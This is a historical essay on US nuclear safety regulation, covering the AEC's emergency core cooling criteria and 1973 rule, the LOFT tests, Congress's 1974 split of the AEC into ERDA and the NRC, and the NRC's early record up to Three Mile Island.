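When the AEC announced the interim criteria, it already had written objections from its own specialists, but it presented a disputed judgement as settled. None of this showed that the agency secretly expected the cooling to fail. Most of the dissenters wanted stricter limits or better experiments, and the AEC later maintained that none of the experts its opponents cited had called for plants to shut down.

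The AEC deserves some credit for releasing its files, since it had been far more secretive about the WASH-740 update. Ford and Kendall called the hearing "a watershed event" because no earlier hearing had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy. Still, the AEC opened its files only after it had issued the criteria and used them in licensing.

### The rule of December 1973

The commissioners announced their decision on 28 December 1973. They kept three of the four interim criteria with changed wording, lowered the temperature limit, and added a limit on how much of the cladding could oxidise.

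| After a loss of coolant | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point of the cladding | No more than 2,300°F | No more than 2,200°F |
| Oxidation at any point | No figure, but the cladding must cool before it is too brittle to survive | No more than 17% of the wall's thickness |
| Total reaction with water or steam | No more than 1% of the cladding | No more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
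| Shape of the core | Water must still be able to cool it | The same, in more general terms |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required, for as long as radioactive decay makes it necessary |

The two numerical limits on the cladding came largely from tests at Oak Ridge. Philip Rittenhouse and D. O. Hobson had heated tubes in steam, plunged them into water and cut them into short rings. Hobson then squashed the rings, some slowly and some with a blow, and fitted the pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent before it broke. Hache and Chung, who reviewed the hearing's records, explain how the regulatory staff turned these results into a rule.

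Oak Ridge's witnesses suggested that the cladding should still be able to bend at about 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water refilling the core. In the slow tests, it could no longer do so once the two brittle layers made up 44 per cent of the original wall. The staff calculated that keeping oxidation below 17 per cent would keep the brittle layers below 44 per cent. The manufacturer Combustion Engineering had also squashed rings of cladding, and only those above 17 per cent oxidation had failed. The commissioners noted the "remarkable uniformity of opinion" about the 17 per cent figure.

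A limit on temperature was needed as well as a limit on oxidation. Six of Oak Ridge's samples had spent only two minutes at 2,400°F. All six broke without bending, even though more than 65 per cent of each wall was still metal that would normally bend. At that temperature, the metal under the brittle layers absorbs enough oxygen to become brittle too. The commissioners therefore set the limit at 2,200°F and wrote that the evidence "would not support a choice of a less conservative limit".

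The manufacturers had more encouraging evidence from tests in which hot tubes survived being plunged into water. The commissioners called these results "reassuring" but would not base the limits on them, because in a reactor the supports that hold the rods in place might also pull on them as they cooled, and nobody could calculate all the forces. The commissioners used evidence more carefully here than the AEC had in June 1971.

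The rule also set requirements for the calculations. Companies now had to account for cladding that swelled and burst, which could block the flow of water and let steam get inside the tube. But they continued to use computer models to show that their plants met the limits, as they had under the interim criteria.

### Time and temperature

The AEC required companies to calculate oxidation with an equation that L. Baker and L. C. Just of Argonne had published in 1962:

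w² = 33,300,000 × *t* × e^(−22,900/*T*)

Here *w* is the mass of zirconium reacted in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, *t* is the time in seconds, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins.

If the tube wall is 0.635 millimetres thick, each square centimetre of it contains about 415 milligrams of metal, and 17 per cent of that is about 70 milligrams. By the equation, w² grows by about 6.2 every second at 2,200°F (1,478 kelvins), so it reaches 70², or 4,900, after about 790 seconds. The cladding could therefore stay at the maximum temperature for about 13 minutes before it exceeded the oxidation limit.

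It would take about 47 minutes at 2,000°F, about seven and a half at the old limit of 2,300°F, and less than three at 2,500°F. Lowering the limit to 2,200°F therefore gave the emergency water almost twice as long to arrive. If a tube bursts and steam reaches both sides, each side needs to react only half as much. Because *w* grows with the square root of time, that takes a quarter as long, or just over three minutes at 2,200°F.

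In 1971 Oak Ridge found serious embrittlement after both a short exposure at 2,500°F and a much longer one at 1,950°F. The equation helps to explain this because it gives similar amounts of reacted metal for the two exposures, about 60 milligrams per square centimetre for the first and 51 for the second.

The equation tends to overestimate oxidation, which gave the rule an extra margin of safety. Hache and Chung warn that the 17 per cent limit depends on this overestimate. With a more accurate equation, the AEC would have needed a lower limit.

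### The critics go to court

The AEC issued Pilgrim's operating licence in September 1972, while the hearing was still under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists appealed on ten grounds and lost on all ten in 1974. The D.C. Circuit also ruled that a licensing board did not have to repeat the regulatory staff's work on undisputed safety questions. The judges wrote that it "borders on the ludicrous" to suppose that Congress had expected a board's two technical members to do so.

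In 1973 Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to stop twenty plants from operating, arguing that the AEC had licensed them using incomplete and unverified information. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973), they also said that the AEC had ignored both the ACRS and the heads of its own cooling research.

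The district court refused to order the plants closed, partly because closing them would be expensive for utilities and the public. It dismissed the case, ruling that Nader and his allies should have gone to the AEC first. They then went to the AEC, which also turned them down. The appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal in May 1975, more than a year after the final rule had replaced the interim criteria.

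In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the D.C. Circuit objected that Nader and Friends of the Earth had not taken part in the rulemaking. It also reasoned that if critical testimony were enough to close a plant, the agency could not hold a hearing on stricter standards without putting every existing licence in doubt.

That is a good reason not to close plants automatically, but together the two cases meant that outsiders could contest the cooling criteria themselves only in the rulemaking hearing. The licensing board had sent the Union of Concerned Scientists there, and the court would not reopen the question for people who had not taken part. AEC employees ran the hearing, and the AEC's commissioners made the decision. As in the Detroit case of 1961, the courts did not decide whether the reactors were safe.

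### What happened when the pipe broke

The best evidence on that question came after the AEC was abolished. On 9 December 1978, engineers in Idaho simulated a broken pipe in the LOFT reactor with nuclear fuel in the core, and they repeated the test at higher power on 12 May 1979. Both times, they simulated a complete break in one of the four pipes that carry water into a large pressurised-water reactor and assumed that some of the emergency equipment had failed.

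| | December 1978 | May 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output before the break | 25 megawatts | 37 megawatts |
| Hottest cladding | 961°F | 1,186°F |
| Time of highest temperature | 6 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Emergency water starts to flow | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Core full of water again | 55 seconds | 55 seconds |

The cladding stayed more than 1,000 degrees below the limit. It had cooled by about eight seconds after the break, before any emergency water entered. Leach and Linebarger (1979), in *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, traced this early cooling to the flow at the break. When hot water from the core reached the break, the outflow dropped sharply. For about two seconds, more water entered the vessel than left it, and the excess went up through the core.

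The computer model had not predicted the early cooling in the first test. The engineers adjusted it to match that test, but it again failed to predict the early cooling in the second. Its errors were on the safe side, because it predicted higher fuel temperatures than the engineers measured.

These two tests were not a hard trial of the emergency system, because the reactor's own water had done so much of the cooling. The engineers had also left the main pumps running. In a later test, they cut the power to the pumps and let them slow down in a way that prevented the early cooling. The cladding reached 1,479°F, about 700 degrees below the limit, and the emergency water refilled the core and cooled the fuel within 65 seconds.

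The regulatory staff and the manufacturers were therefore probably right that emergency cooling would work, and by a wide margin. The LOFT results do not support the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that it was "likely to fail". Some doubt remains because LOFT was so much smaller than a commercial reactor. Leach and Linebarger calculated that the early cooling would probably also happen in a large plant, but they had to use the same kind of model that had just failed to predict it at LOFT.

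The critics were right to doubt the models. A technical review quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (1975) found that "no computer code now exists" that could adequately describe how water flows in a damaged reactor. It also reported that many reactor designers thought the new criteria far too strict. Both views were reasonable, because someone can be fairly sure that a system has a large safety margin without being able to calculate it. As late as 1977, Oak Ridge National Laboratory acknowledged that experiments had not verified many of the figures used in the accident models.

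The AEC could not have known in 1971 that LOFT would succeed seven years later, so that success does not excuse what the agency told the public at the time.

The hearing may also have focused attention on the wrong kind of accident. Largely because of it, the NRC later devoted most of its safety research to loss-of-coolant accidents, although they were only one of some 47 kinds of event that plant owners had to analyse. Researchers thought mainly about big pipes breaking. In March 1979 a small leak led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and LOFT's managers brought forward their tests of small leaks. In the first test, run without nuclear heat on 31 May, the gauge on the tank that controls the reactor's pressure showed more water than the tank contained. The engineers concluded that their models were less accurate for small leaks than for large ones.

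### The rule since 1973

The 2,200°F and 17 per cent limits are still in force. In 1988, after LOFT and other experiments had shown how cautious the required calculations were, the NRC let companies calculate the accident realistically instead of using the old assumptions, provided that they worked out the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. This allowed some plants to run at higher power.

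Later research mostly supported the AEC's numbers for new fuel. Chung and Garde (1979) found them conservative in tests at Argonne, where they quenched hot cladding and then struck the tubes that survived. But researchers also discovered that cladding absorbs hydrogen during long use and when it bursts in steam, which nobody at the hearing seems to have known. Hache and Chung report that above about 700 parts per million of hydrogen, cladding can become brittle even when less than 17 per cent of the wall has oxidised.

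The rule's broader requirement, that water must still be able to cool the core, has turned out to be useful. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised its interim version as too vague to mean anything. The *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*, by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, describes the rule's two numerical limits as stand-ins for this goal. The AEC kept the goal in the rule partly to guard against kinds of failure it had not foreseen.

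On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest rewrite of its reactor rules in decades, following an order from President Trump. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would leave the existing cooling rule in place and add an optional alternative. A company that chose the alternative would divide pipe breaks into two groups by size. It could treat the larger breaks less strictly because they are so unlikely, and with the NRC's approval it could count on some equipment that did not meet the standards for safety systems. It would have 60 days instead of 30 to report significant errors in its models.

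In 1972, the AEC refused to let anyone discuss how likely a pipe break was. Under the proposal, that likelihood would help decide how strict the rules are. Milton Shaw, who thought the sudden break of a main pipe in two was a fantasy, would have approved. Far more operating experience now supports his view, though a company would still have to inspect its largest pipes for deterioration.

The NRC also wants to make it easier for companies to use more highly enriched fuel, which can stay in a reactor longer. Such fuel may break into fragments and escape from burst cladding, a problem the 1973 limits do not address. Researchers in Idaho have begun testing fuel under loss-of-coolant conditions again. World Nuclear News' *US restores loss of coolant safety testing capability* describes their experiment as the first of its kind in America for more than 35 years.

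In February 2026, the NRC planned to publish the final version of its rewrite on 23 November. By July, its chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming only to have the commissioners review it around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

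## Why did Congress split the agency in 1974, and what exactly did it separate?

Congress split the AEC as part of a larger plan to put most federal energy research in one agency. Criticism of the AEC for both promoting and regulating nuclear power influenced that plan but did not prompt it. The Energy Reorganization Act gave the licensing of commercial plants to a commission whose only job was regulation. The laboratories, the weapons programme and most government reactors went to the new research agency, which, like the AEC, judged the safety of its own work.

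### The ruling on Calvert Cliffs

In July 1971, less than a month after the AEC's interim cooling criteria took effect, a federal appeals court ruled against the agency in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Local opponents worried that the plant's warm water would harm the bay. The AEC had long said that it could regulate only radiation hazards, and a court had agreed in 1969. But the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required every federal agency to consider how its major decisions would affect the environment.

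The AEC took eleven months to issue rules under the new law, and the rules required little of its licensing boards. A board could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. If another agency had certified that a plant met its water standards, the board had to accept the certification. At any hearing announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after the law took effect, nobody could raise environmental effects other than radiation. The AEC argued that a faster change would delay plants when the country was short of electricity.

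Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that this "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC now had to weigh each plant's environmental harm against its benefits, even if the company had already started building. Its staff had to write new reviews for dozens of plants.

The ruling added less to the evidence that the AEC put reactors first than opponents of nuclear power thought. In January 1972 another court found that the Federal Power Commission, which had no reactors to promote, was relying on an applicant's environmental statement instead of writing its own. Agencies with a heavy caseload had reason to dislike the law whether or not they ran a development programme. The ruling against the AEC also delayed licences, so the industry had less reason to prefer a regulator that favoured it.

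### Two new chairmen

James Schlesinger, an economist from the White House budget office, replaced Glenn Seaborg as AEC chairman in August 1971. He decided not to appeal the Calvert Cliffs ruling. That October he told nuclear executives not to expect the AEC to fight their political battles, and said its proper role was as a referee. L. Manning Muntzing, a lawyer from outside the nuclear industry, replaced Harold Price, who had directed regulation since 1961.

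Schlesinger left in early 1973 to run the Central Intelligence Agency. On 6 February President Nixon named Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist, as his successor, and Physics Today's *Ray appointed chairman of AEC* noted that she was the first woman in the post. In May she moved reactor safety research from Milton Shaw's Reactor Development division to a new division under Herbert Kouts, the former ACRS chairman. Shaw resigned soon afterwards. Commissioner James Ramey, who had supported him, left when his term ended that summer.

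Ray had dealt with the most specific complaint about the AEC's safety research without help from Congress. The managers of that research no longer worked for the man building the breeder. But a year later the Senate Committee on Government Operations found all 54 of them still on the development side of the AEC, not under the regulators. Another chairman could also have reversed the change as easily as Ray had made it.

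### A new energy agency

Nixon's first reorganisation plan, in January 1971, would have merged seven cabinet departments into four. It followed the advice of a council led by the businessman Roy Ash and had nothing to do with reactor safety. One of the four, a Department of Natural Resources, would have set the policy and budget for the AEC's research and development. The AEC would otherwise have stayed as it was, both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

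The detailed plan reached Congress on 25 March 1971, while the regulators were still assessing the semiscale tests. Senators held hearings on the new department that summer but took no further action.

The plan that Nixon announced on 29 June 1973 went much further. It had three parts:

- a Department of Energy and Natural Resources, much like the one he had proposed in 1971;
- an Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which would combine the AEC's laboratories and weapons plants with most of the government's research on coal and other fuels;
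- a Nuclear Energy Commission, which would keep the AEC's licensing and regulatory work.

Nixon also proposed spending $10 billion on energy research over five years. In 1973 energy had ranked only eighth among fourteen categories of federal research spending, with less than 4 per cent of the total.

According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, the plan changed between 1971 and 1973 because officials had come to see energy research as more important and wanted to make the best use of the AEC's facilities. The change meant that the regulatory staff had to move elsewhere, because an agency responsible for coal, solar and nuclear research could hardly also license nuclear plants.

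In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States because it was supplying arms to Israel. On 7 November Nixon asked Congress on national television to deal with ERDA first, because his officials feared that the proposed department, which was more controversial, would delay everything else. The House passed a bill to create ERDA and the Nuclear Energy Commission about six weeks later, but the Senate did not pass one until August 1974.

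### Who wanted the split?

Chet Holifield sponsored the House bill. He had defended the AEC for most of his career, and in August 1974 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy still listed him as chairman of its subcommittee on licensing and regulation. He also chaired the House committee that handled government reorganisation. The 1971 plan would have put the AEC's research budget under a department with many other interests. The 1973 plan made the AEC the core of an independent agency with a growing budget and a breeder programme, which probably made it easier for him to accept losing the regulators.

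The AEC supported its own abolition. Ray and other commissioners testified for the bill, and a year later the agency recommended that the president sign it. The industry did not resist either. John Simpson of Westinghouse testified at hearings where, by the committee's account, most witnesses from outside the government were generally favourable. Manufacturers had little to lose, since ERDA would continue to develop reactors, and a regulator with a better reputation might make their plants easier to defend.

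The AEC's critics were less enthusiastic about the split than one might expect. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists testified in December 1973, as did representatives of Friends of the Earth and other environmental groups. They wanted a strong regulator but feared that ERDA would be the old AEC under a new name. The committee's figures supported this fear, since the AEC would supply 90 per cent of ERDA's budget and 84 per cent of its permanent staff. Nearly two-thirds of the $724 million that the administration wanted to spend on civilian nuclear fission in fiscal 1975 was for the breeder reactor.

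The Senate bill therefore forbade giving "unwarranted priority" to any single energy technology. The conference report of October 1974, which reconciled the House and Senate versions, replaced this ban with an intention to develop all energy sources "consistent with warranted priorities". It cited solar energy as an example of a source that might deserve priority.

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, who chaired the subcommittee that rewrote the bill, took more interest in the regulator than the administration had. His concerns included the theft of plutonium as well as reactor accidents. The AEC expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, producing 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year. Consultants to the AEC had recently called its protection of such material "entirely inadequate", and the committee noted that 44 pounds might be enough for a terrorist's bomb. In the year to March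 1974, companies had made 455 shipments of potentially explosive quantities of nuclear material, mostly in ordinary trucks without armed guards. (In 2000 the country actually had about 100 reactors.)

### What caused it?

The NRC's short account of its origins attributes the split to attacks on the AEC's regulatory work, but the documents from 1974 put energy research first. The Senate Committee on Government Operations opened its report with the need to consolidate energy research and upgrade regulation, then described separating the AEC's functions as an "additional purpose", in response to "growing criticism". In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), Roy Ash, by then the president's budget director, also listed the bill's first purpose as consolidating research and the second as separation, which he called "a reform long sought by many groups".

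The order of the list in the Senate committee's report is weak evidence of motive, and later in the report the committee called separation "a basic purpose" of the bill. The dates are better evidence. People had been proposing a separate regulator since the 1950s without success. In March 1971 the administration wanted to reorganise much of the government but left alone the AEC's dual mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power. By June 1973 the administration wanted to end that mandate. In the meantime the AEC had lost the Calvert Cliffs case, its experts had disagreed in public about emergency cooling, and the White House had decided to build an energy agency out of the AEC.

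The embargo began too late to explain that proposal, but it explains why the House acted so quickly. The energy plan is probably the main reason the split happened when it did. Without it, the AEC might have survived for some years with a larger regulatory budget and Ray's reforms. Planners who thought the dual mandate harmless could still have moved the regulators into ERDA with everyone else, but years of criticism had made that very hard to propose.

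The old argument that there were too few experts to staff two agencies also no longer held, because the regulatory staff had grown so much.

### How the Senate changed the regulator

The administration's bill would have separated the functions but changed little about the regulator. It would have removed everything except regulation from the AEC and renamed it the Nuclear Energy Commission. The sitting commissioners would have kept their posts without a new Senate vote, and a single director of regulation would have continued to run the staff. The Senate Committee on Government Operations thought that commissioners whose only job was regulation could supervise the work themselves.

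The committee wanted the Senate to vote on every member of the new body, including any who came from the AEC. But if Congress ended the commissioners' terms while keeping their agency, it might be removing executive officials, which the Constitution does not give it the power to do. The committee's bill therefore abolished the AEC and created a new commission with the same regulatory powers.

It also required political balance. The AEC was the only federal regulatory commission without such a rule, and the committee counted all five of its members as Republicans. (Ray won the governorship of Washington State as a Democrat two years later.)

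The Senate committee approved its version by ten votes to none. The House bill still used the name Nuclear Energy Commission, but the final Act followed the committee's version on the main questions.

| | Administration's bill, November 1973 | Senate committee, June 1974 | Final Act, October 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
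| Commissioners | AEC members stay | Senate confirms all five; no more than three from one party; three should have technical expertise | Senate confirms all five; no more than three from one party |
| Senior staff | One director of regulation | Three equal directors | Three directors and an executive director |
| Safety research | ERDA's staff or contractors | The regulator's own office | The regulator's own office |
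| Duty to report defects | None | Directors, officers and employees; fines or prison | Directors and responsible officers; fines |
| Public notice of abnormal events | None | Within 5 days | Within 15 days |
| Technical studies for intervenors | None | Yes, on reasonable request | None |

The Act gave the NRC three offices, one to regulate reactors, one to regulate nuclear materials and guard them against theft, and one to carry out research. The Senate committee had wanted the heads of these offices to report directly to the commissioners. The final Act restored a senior manager, the executive director for operations, but the three heads could still go to the commissioners without that manager's permission. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as at the AEC.

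Intervenors lost the most in the final text. Witnesses had told the committee that a utility might spend between $500,000 and $1 million on a major licensing case, while intervenors were lucky to have $150,000. Most nuclear engineers worked for the AEC or the industry, so even an intervenor with money could struggle to find an expert. The committee wanted the regulator to carry out relevant studies for any party that asked in good faith and needed them to make its case, but the final Act left this out.

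### Whose researchers?

The Senate Committee on Government Operations changed the regulator's research arrangements more than any other aspect of the regulator. Under the administration's bill, the regulators would have asked ERDA to help set research priorities, and ERDA's staff or outside contractors would have done the work. The committee thought this was too close to the existing system, in which the regulators were "wholly dependent" on the development side of the AEC. It wanted the regulators to have enough people to confirm for themselves that the plants they licensed were safe.

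The committee proposed to transfer most of the AEC's 54 safety research managers to the new commission. ERDA could keep those it needed for developing new reactors. It would also keep the laboratories, which had long experience of running expensive facilities, but it would have to carry out the experiments that the regulators requested and paid for. In particular, the committee wanted ERDA to operate the Loss-of-Fluid Test in Idaho mainly for the regulators. ERDA had little use for the test, since its own programme dealt with breeders and gas-cooled reactors.

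The same senators were having a similar argument about the administration's plan to move research on cleaner engines and power stations from the Environmental Protection Agency to ERDA. Senators Edmund Muskie and Jacob Javits objected that an agency cannot enforce air pollution limits sensibly without knowing what the technology can do, and Muskie cited the new nuclear research office as a precedent. Senator Henry Jackson replied that pollution was among the hardest problems in developing new engines and power stations, so ERDA could not do its job without that research.

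Jackson's point applied to reactors too, because safety is part of the design. The committee therefore let both agencies do safety research, ERDA for the reactors it was developing and the regulator for the plants it licensed, even though this meant some duplication. The final Act moved research on alternative car engines to ERDA but did not transfer the monitoring that the Environmental Protection Agency needed for regulation.

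The research office accounts for most of the apparent growth in the regulators' budget. The committee expected their operating budget to rise from $54 million in fiscal 1974 to $125 million in fiscal 1975, but $53 million of the 1975 total was for safety research, which the AEC had managed on its development side. Without that research, the budget would rise by about a third.

Still, control of the money mattered, because with it the NRC could have paid to rebuild the semiscale model, which Stephen Hanauer had been unable to do in 1971. But the NRC could not have stopped the laboratory from dismissing the scientists, because they worked for ERDA's contractors, which got most of their income from ERDA.

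### Defects and abnormal events

The Act also gave the regulator better information about the plants. The Senate Committee on Government Operations counted 861 abnormal occurrences at nuclear plants in 1973. Faulty components caused more than half of them. Valves failed 157 times, and 166 occurrences involved the emergency cooling systems that the AEC had spent eighteen months discussing.

A utility often could not tell that a sealed part was defective until it failed. The people who built the part might know, so the committee wanted component suppliers, as well as plant owners, to report defects. It copied the idea from the Consumer Product Safety Act, which had produced 140 reports of dangerous products in its first year, all of them genuine. The final version required directors and responsible officers of these companies to tell the NRC at once about any defect that could create a substantial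 safety hazard. The NRC had to report significant events to Congress every three months.

These duties would have been useful even without an independent regulator, and Congress could have imposed them on the AEC. But the AEC had been slow to report bad news, as the semiscale tests showed, and the new rule gave the NRC a deadline for informing the public.

### What stayed joined

President Gerald Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the first detailed history of how the Act became law, dates the start of both new agencies to 19 January 1975. The White House expected ERDA to have about $4.2 billion and 7,100 employees in its first year, and the NRC about $140 million and 1,900 employees. ERDA would also have some 85,000 contractor employees in its laboratories and factories.

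Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC, which was hard to avoid because few other people knew how to review a reactor. William Anders, an AEC commissioner and former astronaut, became the NRC's first chairman, and Kouts became its first director of research. The new agency therefore began with the AEC's habits and unfinished cases.

Congress also left the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which both agencies applied, largely unchanged. Its promise to encourage wide participation in nuclear power remained in force. The Senate committee had the AEC's lawyers check whether abolishing the agency, instead of renaming it, would change how the Act applied to its successors, and they found that it would not. Congress did not decide how safe a plant had to be, and companies still had to meet the safety standards that the AEC had written, including the cooling rule of December 1973.

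The largest gap in the NRC's licensing authority was the government's own facilities. ERDA took over the weapons plants, the navy's reactor programme and the AEC's test reactors, and the NRC could license almost none of them. The Act did let the NRC license new demonstration reactors, meant to show that a design could work commercially, and some long-term stores of highly radioactive waste. The breeder planned for Oak Ridge would therefore need an NRC licence. The Senate Committee on Government Operations expected this to speed up the approval of later commercial breeders, because the regulators would learn about the technology earlier.

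For everything else, ERDA regulated safety itself. The committee recognized this problem and wanted one of ERDA's six assistant administrators to inspect and audit safety throughout the agency. But that official reported to the same administrator as the heads of the nuclear and weapons programmes. The AEC had tried much the same arrangement in 1959, when it put regulation under an assistant general manager.

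Much of the work in weapons plants was secret, which was a reason to keep them out of a public licensing process but not a reason to think them safe. The committee noted that radioactive waste, most of it from the weapons programme, was leaking from temporary tanks, and the Act exempted existing storage sites from licensing. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977. The department's historian, Eric Boyle, says that more than two-thirds of its recent budgets have gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, which includes maintaining the weapons and cleaning up such sites (Department of Energy, 2025).

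### The end of the Joint Committee

The 1974 Act left the Joint Committee in place, so the same small group in Congress oversaw both the NRC and ERDA's nuclear work, and the regulator still answered to legislators who wanted reactors built. But the Joint Committee was losing control of nuclear policy. The House and Senate government operations committees had written the Act, and ERDA's work on coal and solar energy interested many members who had never dealt with the AEC.

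Late in 1974 Congress passed a bill that required the Joint Committee's members to report on nuclear energy to their own chambers every year. The Atomic Energy Commission wrote in one of its last letters to the budget office that it had no objection. The committee was also losing its strongest members. Clinton Anderson had retired in 1973, Holifield left Congress at the end of 1974, and John Pastore left two years later.

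In January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation. The Senate did the same soon afterwards, and Congress abolished the committee by law that September. Other committees divided its work. In the Senate, the environment committee oversaw the NRC, the energy committee handled civilian reactor development, and the armed services committee handled nuclear weapons.

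## Did the separate regulator put safety first?

The NRC had no reactors to develop and no budget to promote them, yet in its first thirty years it sometimes let the industry's costs and convenience influence safety decisions. At other times it made decisions that cost the industry a lot of money, as in March 1979, when it shut five plants because of an error in their earthquake calculations. Its two worst failures, at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, resulted at least as much from complacency and poor information as from any wish to protect the industry.

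### A candle and four resignations

In March 1975, two months after the NRC opened, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cable. The insulation caught fire and burned for more than seven hours. According to Walker and Wellock, the fire nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors. The plant had backup systems, but their cables ran so close together that a single fire could disable several of them, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

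The AEC had approved the design, so the NRC is better judged by its response than by the fire itself. It issued guidelines on fire protection in 1976 but did not make binding rules for plants already running until 1980. It then exempted many of those plants from parts of the rules. Some exemptions were reasonable, because rerouting cables in a finished plant is difficult and there are other ways to protect them. Still, five years was a long time to go without binding rules on a known weakness.

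In January 1976 Robert Pollard resigned as an NRC engineer coordinating the review of the Indian Point 3 reactor near New York City. Minutes later he told the television programme *60 Minutes* in an interview that it would be "just a matter of luck" if Indian Point never had a major accident. Three General Electric engineers also quit over safety a few days before the broadcast. The NRC investigated Pollard's claim that his managers had brushed off his concerns, and concluded that they had considered them and disagreed with him (Walker 2004, *Three Mile Island*).

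The investigators worked for the agency Pollard was accusing, so their verdict deserves some caution. But the resignations proved only that qualified people disagreed about how safe the plants were. Indian Point's last two reactors closed in 2020 and 2021 without a major accident. This does not refute Pollard, because he had said avoiding one would take luck.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In October 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, the final version of the Reactor Safety Study that Norman Rasmussen had begun for the AEC.

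Rasmussen's team studied two plants in detail, one of each main type. For each possible accident they drew an event tree, which starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and branches at every safety system, depending on whether it works. To estimate how often a system would fail, they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the pumps, valves, power supplies and human mistakes that might cause it. They then multiplied the probabilities along a branch to get the likelihood of that accident.

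Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000, and the core will lose its cooling once in 10 million years. Now suppose that their cables share a tray, and that one time in 1,000 a single fault disables both. The core will lose its cooling about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often. The estimate therefore depends on how well analysts find weaknesses that systems share, and Browns Ferry had just revealed one.

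The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of operation, but that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The executive summary compared nuclear power with fires, dam failures, air crashes, earthquakes and other hazards, and called its risks very small. Critics inside and outside the NRC replied that the team had missed many ways an accident could happen and that its data did not support these comparisons.

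In 1977, after complaints in Congress, the NRC asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, to lead an outside review of the study. His group reported in September 1978 that the method was a real advance and that the NRC should use it more. But the group thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers, and could not say whether they were too high or too low. It also called the executive summary a poor account of the study. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary.

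The NRC had endorsed a document that made its licensees look good for three years. But it paid for the review that discredited the document, published the review and changed its position within four months. The AEC, by contrast, had kept its update of WASH-740 from the public for eight years.

Another criticism by Lewis's group, which attracted less attention, was that the NRC had not adjusted its research or rules to reflect how much of the risk the study had traced to small leaks, minor disturbances and human error.

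### Five plants and a minus sign

On 13 March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors in Maine, New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia to shut down. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed pipes in all five with a computer program that added up earthquake stresses incorrectly.

An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once. The program added the resulting stresses as positive and negative numbers, so stresses of 10 and −10 came to zero. In a real earthquake the two peaks may not cancel, and the pipe may have to bear much of both. A common method is to square the stresses, add the squares and take the square root, which here gives about 14.

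The NRC closed the plants because it no longer had a sound reason to believe that their safety systems would survive a strong earthquake. It did so even though nobody had found a damaged pipe, and such an earthquake was unlikely at any of the sites in the months it would take to redo the calculations. The owners had to find replacement power just as the revolution in Iran was pushing up the price of oil. A regulator that put the industry first would have let the plants run while the engineers corrected their work.

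### Three Mile Island

Fifteen days later, on 28 March, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but confusing instrument readings led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, and they cut the flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped.

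President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that preventing another such accident would require fundamental changes, above all in the NRC's attitudes. By Walker's account, the commission thought that the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" had survived in the NRC, which "sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience". One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

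The Kemeny Commission had some specific evidence for this. In 1975 the NRC had considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the trade association that had reviewed the WASH-740 drafts, objected that the instruments were meant for accidents worse than plants were required to withstand. The NRC delayed the requirement, and the lack of a full display of core temperatures added to the confusion in March 1979. The NRC had also decided not to require stricter emergency plans at plants already running. Its chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said it had to balance cost against safety, but a congressional committee found that the cost would not be significant. Congress's auditors had found cases in which the NRC reduced a fine to spare a company financial hardship.

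Other failures had little to do with favouring anybody. The NRC looked closely only at equipment it classed as "safety-related". It excluded the relief valve that stuck open because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and it excluded the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it.

The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island, and the operators had also interrupted the emergency cooling. One of them stopped the leak in time. The NRC told other plants about the incident under the heading "valve malfunction" and did not mention what the operators had done. An NRC inspector who saw the danger spent about five months in 1978 trying to interest his superiors in it. He eventually bypassed them and met two of the commissioners a week before the accident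 at Three Mile Island.

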